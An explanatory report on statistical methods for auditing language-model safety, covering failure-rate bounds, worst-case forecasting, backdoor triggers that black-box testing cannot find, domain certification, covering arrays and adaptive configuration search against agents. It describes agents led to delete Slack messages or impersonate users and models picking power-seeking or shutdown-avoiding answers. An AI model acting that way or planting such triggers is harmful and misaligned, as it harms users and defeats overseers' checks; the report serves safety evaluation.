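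Requests to a general assistant vary much more. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30 percent of ChatGPT prompts fall into just 66 kinds of task. But two prompts of the same kind can have very different risks, as Angell and colleagues' rewordings did. For general assistants, auditors need requests that the developer had no access to during training.

### Clopper-Pearson intervals

If some tests fail, the auditor can use a Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934. Let X be the number of failures in n tests, and suppose the auditor observes x of them. The lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U satisfy

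P(X ≥ x | p_L) = α/2 and P(X ≤ x | p_U) = α/2,

where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. At any failure rate below p_L, seeing x or more failures would be too unlikely, and at any rate above p_U, seeing x or fewer would be. Four failures in 1,000 tests give an interval from 0.11 to 1.02 percent. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the method splits the 5 percent between the two limits.

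*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) calculates such intervals for the same model and prompt at two temperatures. The model gave no harmful replies at 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. It gave four at 1.0, and both limits jumped each time one appeared. An auditor who had tested only the lower temperature would have found no evidence of harm. But the difference could be luck. If both temperatures were equally risky and had equal numbers of samples, all four harmful replies would come from the same temperature one time in eight.

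The method requires the auditor to choose n in advance. An auditor who keeps testing and stops when the interval looks good will report a bound that is too low more than 5 percent of the time.

The auditor also has to state which distribution the requests come from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The auditor writes a short program that describes a distribution of prompts, and the software draws independent prompts from it and calculates the interval. In one example, Qwen-VL, a model that can process images, advised a self-driving car on right turns in the rain. The tests showed with high confidence that at most 10 percent of the model's responses were safe. This result does not apply to left turns in dry weather, which would need another program and set of tests.

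### Searching the tree of replies

Sampling can't prove a lower bound above zero on the rate of harmful replies until it produces one. For a single prompt, an auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can do better by searching the tree of possible replies, as Lin and colleagues did. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, "Here" had a probability of 0.67 percent at temperature 1. If a harmful continuation has a probability of 0.3 after that opening, the whole reply has a probability of 0.2 percent. Finding this reply proves that the model answers the prompt harmfully at least 0.2 percent of the time. Unlike a bound from sampling, this one is certain, and each further harmful reply the search finds raises it.

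The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues' program explores branches that are both fairly probable and close to a direction associated with harm. They compute this direction by taking the model's average activations over 64 harmful replies and subtracting the average over 64 harmless ones. If the direction is misleading, the program finds fewer harmful replies, but the lower bound is still valid because it counts only replies the program found.

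In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They allowed sampling and a tree search about 1,000 tokens of output each, and let the model choose only among its ten most likely tokens at each step. At temperature 1, sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least about 4 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, its lower bound was only about 4 × 10^−19.

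But a reply that names one of the chemicals may not be useful. The program counted one reply that listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient.

A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. In this experiment, the true probability could be 4 in 10 million or 5 percent, and the lower bound would be correct either way.

To get an upper bound, a program must also add up the harmless replies. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that does this. If the harmful replies it has found have a total probability of H, and the harmless ones a total of S, then the probability p of a harmful reply satisfies

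H ≤ p ≤ 1 − S.

For example, if H is 0.02 and S is 0.93, p is between 0.02 and 0.07. The remaining 0.05 is the total probability of the replies that the program hasn't checked. The program always checks the most probable unchecked branch next.

This method gives guaranteed upper bounds, but only for one prompt at a time and for short replies. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights and limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. They used a loose standard for safety, calling a prompt safe if the probability of a bad reply was at most 10 percent. In a test for insecure code with 300 prompts on Qwen3-4B, the method classified 54 prompts as safe and 103 as risky, and left the other 143 unclassified. Longer replies have many more possible paths, and a reply that is harmless after 32 tokens may become harmful later. The bounds also assume temperature 1 and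 unchanged weights.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches by drawing prompts at random and checking each one with the tree search. To test privacy, they put requests for email addresses into contexts designed to make a model reveal them. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of these contexts gave each model more than a 10 percent chance of revealing an address from a leaked collection. This, too, is a lower bound, because they counted undecided prompts as not risky.

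### Estimating rare failures

When auditors cannot establish a bound, they can estimate the probability of a rare failure. Doing so by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies from each of five models for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them over the 10,000 samples, as judged by another model.

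With access to the weights, they needed far fewer samples. They changed the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change, a technique called importance sampling. For k replies x_1 to x_k, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) · P(x_i) / Q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, P is the reply's probability under the original model, and Q its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is a thousand times as likely under the unsafe version therefore counts for only a thousandth. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. But the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful reply that the original gives.

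Auditors without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models write extremely long replies. Suppose an auditor generates prompts at random, keeps the 10 percent with the longest replies, and generates new prompts whose replies are at least as long as the shortest one kept. The auditor then keeps the top 10 percent of this group and generates a third group in the same way. If 30 percent of the replies in the third group exceed the length that counts as extreme, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. Eshra and colleagues estimated such probabilities with as few as 200 prompts for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

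Eshra and colleagues generated these prompts by using another language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so none came from users. Using a different model for this step changed the results. They warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

### Forecasting the worst request

Users will send far more queries than any test contains, so the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict how much worse. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior in question. An auditor can estimate this probability by sampling many replies, or use token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence.

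The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, the highest values in many kinds of data become rarer in a regular pattern called a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which S equals 1/n.

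Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10^−4 for the worst of 100 queries and 10^−3 for the worst of 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a quarter, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.7, or about 2 percent.

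Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50. For safety, it is usually better for a forecast to be too high than too low, and only 34 percent of the method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

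Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. The researchers' predictions of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75 percent of the time.

The method can also forecast behavior across configurations. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely a Claude model was to choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of that probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 for questions on which no system prompt in the initial test had pushed the probability above 0.5, where a developer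 most needs a warning. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to agents.

All these forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not test cases where they differ. People who want a harmful answer may adapt their requests to the model, and new products bring new kinds of request. Changing the temperature alters the elicitation probabilities, so the auditor would have to measure them again and fit a new line.

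The forecasts can fail even if nothing changes. The line depends on only ten scores, and the experiments extended it to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A popular model may answer billions of requests a day. The line also can't predict an isolated exception, such as the hidden skill of a password-locked model.

### Hidden triggers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how little an auditor can learn about such exceptions from a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a share ε of the test requests contain a trigger that makes the model misbehave, and on all other requests the model acts exactly like a safe one. With independent requests, the auditor needs about

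ln(1/0.05) / ε ≈ 3/ε

tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding the trigger. For a trigger in one request out of 1,000, this is about 3,000 tests, and for one in a million it is three million.

A trigger that is rare in tests may be common in use. An autonomous car's test data may contain few snowy roads, while some customers drive in snow on almost every trip. Let δ be the share of real requests that contain the trigger, and L the difference it makes to the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any way of estimating the harm from m tests, the average error in the worst case is at least

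(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test requests but in a fifth of real ones, and always causes the maximum harm. After 100,000 tests, the worst-case average error is still at least 4.5 percentage points. But if the auditor drew requests from real use, 14 would be enough to find the trigger with 95 percent confidence.

Srivastava shows that choosing each request after seeing the earlier answers may not help an auditor. In the proof, a hash function gives every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. The auditor does not know the function, and the answers to other inputs reveal nothing about it. Every new request therefore has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and the probability that m requests include one is at most mε. If one input in a million is a trigger, half a million requests chosen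 this way have at most a 50 percent chance of finding one.

Triggers scattered at random are also rare in ordinary use, which makes this result less alarming. Real triggers often have more structure. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, auditors who could read the training data used it to choose which prompts to try.

Srivastava's cryptographic result deals with triggers that one person can set off at will. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves if the function turns the second string into the first. Someone with the key can calculate a matching second string for any first string. Without the key, an auditor with any realistic amount of computing power has almost no chance of finding a match.

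The proof assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the auditor can't run the function. An auditor who could run it would easily find a trigger, because any second string forms a matching pair with the function's output for that string.

Ordinary users cannot reach the hidden behavior, but the key holder can trigger it with almost no effort. The result is therefore most relevant when someone with access to the model might have planted a backdoor. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces models like this.

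### What access to the internals adds

An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities, as developers do with modified copies, or use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and guesses whether a trigger is present. If the auditor knows how often the probe is wrong, the errors can be corrected. Suppose it flags 90 percent of requests with a trigger and 10 percent of those without one, and it flags 26 percent of all requests. The share s of requests with a trigger then satisfies

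0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.26,

so s is 20 percent.

With a probe this accurate, about 62,000 requests are enough to estimate the harm in real use to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, according to Srivastava's formula. The formula assumes that the auditor has a sample of real requests and knows the probe's error rates, but measuring those rates would require examples of the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have. If the auditor could judge the harm in real replies directly, a sample of about 740 would be enough for the same precision without a probe, by a standard calculation. A probe is more useful when the auditor can monitor activations but can't easily tell whether a reply did harm.

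### An upper bound for every prompt

The statistical bounds apply to a distribution of requests, and the tree search applies to one prompt at a time. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) found an upper bound that holds for every prompt, including untested ones. Their method, VALID, is meant for products with a narrow subject, such as a health service's chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

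VALID uses a large general model and a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The large model writes a reply y to a prompt x. The guide then calculates how probable that reply is, without seeing the prompt. Write L(y | x) for the large model's probability, G(y) for the guide's, and N for the number of tokens in the reply. A program around the two models, the wrapper, releases the reply only if

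L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where the developer chooses k. If the reply fails this check, the large model tries again. After T failed tries, the wrapper declines to answer.

On each try, the large model writes y with probability L(y | x), and the wrapper releases y only if that probability is no more than 2^(kN) · G(y). One try therefore can't release y with a higher probability than this, and over T tries

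P(y released | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 2^−10, or about 1 in 1,000, the limit on that reply's probability is 2^(100 − 200), or about 10^−30. If the guide gives each token of an ordinary medical answer a probability of 1 in 16, the limit is 2^(100 − 80), or 2^20. Since no probability exceeds 1, this limit doesn't constrain the medical answer.

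VALID makes a model safer but also rejects some good answers. Emde and colleagues tested it on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a guide with 184 million weights. Llama 3 8B alone scored 73.4 percent on a medical benchmark. When they required a limit of at most 10^−5 for every off-topic answer in their test set, the score fell to 66.7 percent, and at 10^−10 it fell to 47.7 percent. The developer must also train the guide and run it on every reply.

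The limit applies to each exact reply separately, and the same harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. But if 100,000 different replies were forbidden, each with that limit, their total probability could be as high as 10^−4. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so it could give more than 30,000 forbidden replies in that time. Emde and colleagues could not add up the limits for all forbidden replies because there are too many to list, so they checked a finite set of examples.

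The guide is also better at detecting the subject of a reply than its meaning. A small guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it could let through dangerous medical advice. Its input doesn't include the question either. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is fine for a question about tax reports but not for one about showers. A general assistant has no narrow subject on which to train a guide.

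Within these limits, the guarantee covers many configurations. System prompts, documents and tool results reach the large model as part of x, so changing them cannot raise the limit. The proof also holds if a customer fine-tunes the large model, as long as the wrapper uses the tuned model's probabilities and the sampling settings that produced the reply. If the wrapper samples at temperature 2 but calculates the probabilities for temperature 1, the proof no longer applies. The limit is for a single request, so someone who retries 1,000 times has up to 1,000 times the chance of succeeding.

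Anyone who can change the guide's weights or the wrapper can remove the guarantee by training the guide on forbidden text, raising k or skipping the check. If a developer publishes the large model's weights, people can run that model without the guide or the wrapper. For a general model on its own, Emde and colleagues know of no certificate better than the trivial one, that the probability of any reply is at most 1.

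## How should an audit choose which configurations to test?

Nobody can yet certify a general model for every prompt, so an auditor has to decide how to allocate a limited number of tests. A common choice is to run many different prompts under a single configuration. For example, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. By default, it set the temperature to 0 and ran each prompt once. All the prompts were in English, and the providers' filters stayed on.

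Scores from such tests are useful for comparing models. Under the same settings, Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and GPT-4o scored 51.4. The tests also reveal weak spots. A model's scores on its best and worst jailbreak categories differed by 47 points on average. But the 98.5 comes from one configuration, so Claude 4.5 could still behave much worse with another system prompt, a higher temperature or an email tool.

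A single run per prompt also hides inconsistency. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that a model that declines on one run and answers on the next can get the same accuracy score as a consistent model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) measures how consistently the same prompts jailbreak a model across different generation settings, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.76. For GPT-4o mini, jailbreak success rates differed by at most 0.62 percentage points across settings, but agreement was only 0.675, so the prompts that succeed can change while the average stays almost the same.

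### An audit with 2,160 configurations

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model takes harmful actions in products built on it, and limits each setting to a short list of values.

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, customer service, coding, role-play, strict safety, "finish without asking" | 6 |
| Tools | None, web search, code, email, all three | 5 |
| Training state | As released, tuned on harmless data, tuned on a narrow task, helpful-only | 4 |
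| Sampling | Temperature 0, 0.7 or 1 | 3 |
| Reasoning | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Filters | On, off | 2 |

These lists give 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,160 configurations. At 2,000 runs each, the full grid takes 4.32 million runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex agent run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the grid would cost at least $21.6 million. Short chat replies cost much less, but adding one more setting with four values would quadruple the total in either case.

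### Covering every pair

Software testers use covering arrays as a standard way to reduce the number of configurations to test. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once. For example, a strength-2 array for three on-off settings includes all four combinations of values for each pair of settings.

| Test | Web search | Email | Filter |
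|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

With three on-off settings, four tests can cover all four combinations of every pair of settings, compared with eight tests for the full grid. The reduction grows quickly with the number of settings. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that covers every pair among ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations.

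None of the four tests in the small array has search and email on with the filter off. If only that combination leads an agent to read a malicious web page and then email private data to a stranger, the tests would miss this behavior.

In the larger audit, covering every pair takes at least 30 configurations, because there are 30 pairs of system prompt and tool set and each configuration contains only one of them. Thirty are enough if the auditor arranges the other four settings carefully, for a total of 60,000 runs at 2,000 per configuration. Covering every triple takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 configurations, or 240,000 runs.

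A pairwise array leaves many triples untested. The audit has 1,045 possible triples of values, and each configuration contains 20 of them, so 30 configurations can cover at most 600. At least 445, or 43 percent, remain untested. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the untested share to estimate the risk that remains after testing. But an untested triple may be harmless, so the share measures only how much is untested.

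The number of tests in a covering array grows faster with the number of values per setting than with the number of settings. According to NIST, it grows in proportion to v^t log n, where v is the number of values each setting can take, n is the number of settings, and t is the number of settings in each combination the array must cover. Doubling the number of values therefore roughly quadruples the size of a pairwise array (t = 2), and NIST recommends keeping the number of values below about ten per setting.

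Some combinations may be impossible, for example if a provider never lets customers run a tuned model without filters. The auditor can't just delete the affected rows, because a deleted row may be the only one that tests some other pair. Serra and colleagues explain that once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large case. Existing software can still find good arrays, though they may not be the smallest.

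### Do language models fail the way software does?

The case for covering arrays is based on records of software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyze, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures. No failure in any of the data needed more than six conditions.

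If no failure needs more than t conditions, a set of tests that covers every combination of t values will include the conditions for every failure. But an auditor can't know t in advance, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that the method does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs of values can miss many bugs. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, in which testing all pairs detected over 80 percent of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

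Nobody has shown that language models follow the same pattern. Kuhn and colleagues restrict their argument to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. But a system prompt can be any text, and an agent's next step depends on everything so far in the task. Ordinary software also usually fails every time a bug's conditions are met, so one test per row may be enough. A language model may fail only once in a thousand runs under the same conditions, so each row needs many runs.

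Researchers have started to use covering arrays on language models (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*). According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier work on deep learning in general used the arrays to produce varied tests but didn't model how the factors interact. Estimating those interactions takes a lot of data. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on question answering. A formula with a term for every pair of components overfitted the results, meaning it partly described noise. That experiment measured accuracy, and the interactions that matter for safety may be stronger or weaker.

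### What the categories leave out

A covering array needs a finite list of values, so the auditor must first reduce free text and weights to categories. This step leaves out most of the configuration space. If the auditor chooses six system prompts, for example, the array covers those six and provides little evidence about the other prompts a customer might write.

Testers of ordinary software divide a variable's values into classes and assume that the software behaves alike for every value in a class. This assumption is weak for language models, as Angell and colleagues showed by testing rewordings. The audit also treats "tuned on harmless data" as a single value, although it covers every harmless dataset, and even models tuned on the same dataset can differ in safety when the random seed changes.

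The list of settings can also be incomplete. The failure in *History Anchors* required both a sentence asking for consistency and a history of harmful actions. A pairwise array would include that combination if both settings were listed. The audit of 2,160 configurations has no setting for the history, so even the full grid would miss this failure.

An auditor can reduce the first problem by varying the text within a category. Instead of running one customer-service prompt 2,000 times, the auditor could write or generate 2,000 different ones and run each once. The result would then describe the category's average, though the audit could still miss a rare bad wording. Starting from what could go wrong helps the auditor find settings that belong on the list. Chen and colleagues found that listing unsafe patterns first, as SafeAudit does, worked better than asking a language model for tests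 directly.

### Four ways to spend the runs

Covering combinations is one of four strategies, and each answers a different question.

| Strategy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by real use | How much harm do users encounter now? | Rare configurations hardly appear |
| Covering combinations | Does any listed pair or triple cause trouble? | It treats likely and unlikely trouble alike |
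| Adaptive search | How bad a configuration can a determined tester find? | It may get stuck, and it exaggerates what it finds |
| Testing the edges of each tier | What happens with the fewest restrictions? | The worst case may not be at an edge |

An auditor who samples by real use draws requests from a product's logs, along with the settings active at the time. This is the best way to estimate accidental harm. But a configuration with 0.1 percent of the traffic will appear only about twice in 2,000 draws, and a new product has no logs. The sample should also come from the interface people use, since an app and an API can give different answers.

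A covering array is better than random sampling at finding failures in rarely used configurations. Suppose a failure occurs only when the role-play prompt is combined with the email tool. Thirty configurations drawn at random from the 2,160 would miss that pair about 36 percent of the time, while the pairwise array always includes it. The advantage disappears when a failure requires a particular value for each of the six settings, because either method then has a 1.4 percent chance of including that configuration.

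Testing the edges means testing each access tier in the least restricted setup it can reach. For an API developer, that might be every tool, no safety instructions and the weakest filter allowed. For a fine-tuning customer, it would be a copy of the model trained not to refuse, running behind the provider's filters. This works well when the auditor knows which way a setting affects harm. For example, filters that only block output can't add harm, so an auditor looking for the worst case can leave them off and halve the grid to 1,080 configurations. But a higher temperature, more reasoning or a stricter prompt can make harmful behavior more or less likely, so the auditor has to try several values of each.

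### Searching for the worst configuration

Adaptive search uses early results to choose later tests. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) applied it to agents modeled on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users customize through text files. These files describe the agent's personality, memory, user and scheduled tasks. Users can also install skills, which are instructions for using a service such as Slack.

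The researchers chose 473 popular skills and had a language model invent harmful actions for each, 1,590 in all. For each action, the search began with a freshly installed agent and worked in rounds:

1. The program picked an earlier configuration, usually one that had come close to the harmful action.
2. A language model proposed five changes, each to a single file. The changes had to look ordinary and could not ask for the harmful action.
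3. Each new agent did its task with simulated tools, and a judge model scored the result.
4. The search stopped if an agent took the harmful action, and otherwise continued for up to 25 rounds, or 125 configurations.

A search for configurations that lead agents to take harmful actions succeeded for 39.2 percent of the actions, and for at least one action on 75.1 percent of the skills. A separate judge rated 91.8 percent of the successful configurations as benign. In one case, a principle about keeping things tidy and a scheduled cleanup together led an agent to delete Slack messages in bulk. On a subset of 100 skills, the search worked 38.2 percent of the time, while directly telling the agent to take the harmful action worked only 1.3 percent of the time, because the agents often refused. An audit limited to openly harmful requests would have badly underestimated the harm these agents could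 do.

Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3 percent of the actions. Most successes involved two or three files, and none involved more than five. This resembles the pattern in software, but it is weak evidence that the same rule holds. A search that starts from the default and stops at the first success tends to find small changes, and one file can contain many separate instructions.

Most of the successes were probably real, since human reviewers disagreed with the judge on only about 3 of 200 runs. But the search ran each configuration only once, so it can't distinguish a configuration that usually causes harm from one that did so by chance. If every configuration, including the default, had a 0.4 percent chance of producing the action, a search of 125 runs would have a 39 percent chance of finding it. In the Slack tests, agents impersonated a user after two rounds without any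 change to the files. Rerunning the successful configurations and the default many times would show how much the changes raised the risk.

Auditors can also use adaptive search to look for the safest configuration. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) combined four optional safety instructions with three filter modes, giving 48 configurations of a small Mistral model. Abdulkadir first ran every configuration on 150 prompts, then used the search program Optuna to try 24 configurations on 30 prompts each and retested the five best on all 150. The search found configurations about as good as the best in the full grid. Including the retests, it took 1,470 runs, about a fifth of the grid's 7,200.

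An auditor could reverse the score and use the same program to look for the worst configuration. But the small samples make the rankings unreliable. Adding the "strict" filter to the bare model lowered the success rate of malware requests from 48 to 38 percent, a difference of only five prompts out of 50. The filter names are also misleading, because "strict" blocked a reply only if the classifier's estimate of harm reached 0.8, while "mild" blocked it at 0.5. Abdulkadir acknowledges the small samples and the use of the same classifier to filter the replies and judge the results, which means neither step would catch harm that the classifier missed.

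### Which prompts to repeat

After choosing a configuration, the auditor still has to choose between running more prompts and repeating the same ones. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, then 150 times each in a separate test. The rate of unsafe replies hardly changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate but missed half of the prompts known to produce unsafe replies.

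Repeating every prompt 150 times takes many runs, so the researchers trained a small model on the results of the first five runs to choose which prompts to repeat. It ranked the 4,923 prompts that had not failed yet. Of these, 790 failed in the longer test, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4 percent of them, about two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. Repeating only the top tenth would take about 74,000 runs instead of 738,000. Picking the prompts most similar to those that had already failed was simpler and worked almost as well. The gain was smaller for Gemma 3n E4B, where the top tenth contained 18.7 percent of the prompts that failed only in the longer test. Some of the recorded failures may be mistakes by the judge model, which agreed with a human on only 80 percent of 200 replies.

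The experiment also shows why repeats of one prompt don't count as independent requests. If every prompt had the same 7.5 percent chance of failing, about 32 percent of the prompts would have failed at least once in five runs. Only 13.5 percent did, because the failures were concentrated in certain prompts. Repeating a prompt gives more information about that prompt but little about the others.

To estimate how often a configuration fails in use, an auditor should run 2,000 different requests once each rather than 20 requests 100 times each. If the 2,000 requests are independent and none fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the failure rate. With 20 requests repeated 100 times and no failures, the bound is about 14 percent if each request either always fails or never does, because the repeats then add no information. Repeats are useful for finding out which requests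 can fail at all.

### Correcting for many tests

The worst result in a large set of tests usually looks worse than it is. If 30 configurations all fail 1 percent of the time and an auditor runs each one 200 times, the auditor should expect two failures per configuration, but there is an 80 percent chance that at least one will have five or more. If the auditor reports only that configuration, its failure rate will seem to be at least 2.5 percent.

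The remedy is to retest the worst configurations on fresh requests and calculate each one's failure rate from the new runs alone. The new rate may be lower, but it is a fair estimate for that configuration. Abdulkadir's retests were only partly on fresh requests, because the full sets of prompts presumably included the ones the search had already used.

Good results need a correction too, since some of the 30 configurations could pass by luck. The 0.15 percent bound for 2,000 clean, independent runs holds with 95 percent confidence only for one configuration at a time. A standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent chance of error among the configurations. If all 30 have clean records, the bound for each becomes

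1 − (0.05/30)^(1/2000) ≈ 0.32 percent.

All 30 bounds then hold at once with 95 percent confidence. The correction works even if the auditor uses the same 2,000 requests for every configuration, as long as the requests are independent. The bound also grows slowly as the number of configurations increases. For clean results on the full grid of 2,160, it would rise only to 0.53 percent.

The joint bound covers only the 30 tested configurations and gives no limit for the other 2,130. If the auditor had drawn the 30 at random, and the tests could be relied on to reveal serious problems, the clean results would support a weaker claim about the whole grid, that at most about 10 percent of configurations, or about 200, have such problems. A covering array doesn't support this claim because its configurations are chosen to cover pairs of settings and are not a random sample.

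### Certifying a list of configurations

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use the same kind of correction to certify a set of configurations. The developer first chooses a maximum acceptable risk r and an allowed chance of error δ. For each candidate configuration j, the method calculates a p-value p_j, which limits how likely such good test results would be if the true risk were above r. It certifies the configuration if

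p_j ≤ δ_j, where the δ_j add up to δ.

The chance that the certified set contains any configuration with a risk above r is then at most δ.

Suppose r is 1 percent, δ is 5 percent and the developer runs each configuration 2,000 times. A configuration tested alone would pass with up to 12 failures, by a binomial calculation. If 30 candidates shared δ equally, each would pass with at most 7. The developer can give larger shares to candidates it expects to do better, but has to choose the shares before seeing the results.

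Kang and colleagues tried the method on Llama models with a program that checks each statement as the model writes it and goes back to rewrite any that seem unsafe. The configurations differed in how readily the program went back to rewrite. With r at 10 percent, every certified configuration stayed below the limit in their tests, including tests that added jailbreak text to the requests.

These configurations differed in only one number, so they were much more alike than those in the larger audit. The guarantee also applies to the average risk over requests like those used for calibration, so a new jailbreak could invalidate it. Risk is the score given by a guard model, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, so the certificate doesn't cover kinds of harm that the guard model fails to detect. The method can certify only configurations on the developer's list, and each needs enough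 test results of its own.

### What a report should state

A good audit will usually divide its runs among several strategies, since no single one is suited to every question. With 100,000 runs, the auditor of the 2,160 configurations might allocate 20,000 to logged use, 30,000 to a pairwise array, 10,000 to edges and 20,000 to adaptive search. The remaining 20,000 would allow 2,000 fresh runs of each of the ten worst configurations. The auditor should give a larger share to sampling by real use if the main concern is accidental harm, or to edges and search if it is deliberate misuse.

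Readers can judge an audit's result only if they know what the auditor searched. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for developers who change a model. They would report the test set's size, the date, whether a human or a model judged the replies, and how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards. They would also run new safety tests after changes such as distillation (training a model on another model's output) or preference tuning. But the checklist's section on quantitative safety evidence is optional, and readers can't calculate a bound without numbers.

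For the example audit, a report could contain the following entries, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Space | Six settings and all their values, for API and fine-tuning customers; 2,160 configurations |
| Exclusions | Other languages, images, conversation history, holders of the weights, and system prompts outside the six categories |
| Coverage | Every pair of values; 57 percent of triples |
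| Budget | 100,000 runs, divided by strategy, with the number of different requests and of repeats |
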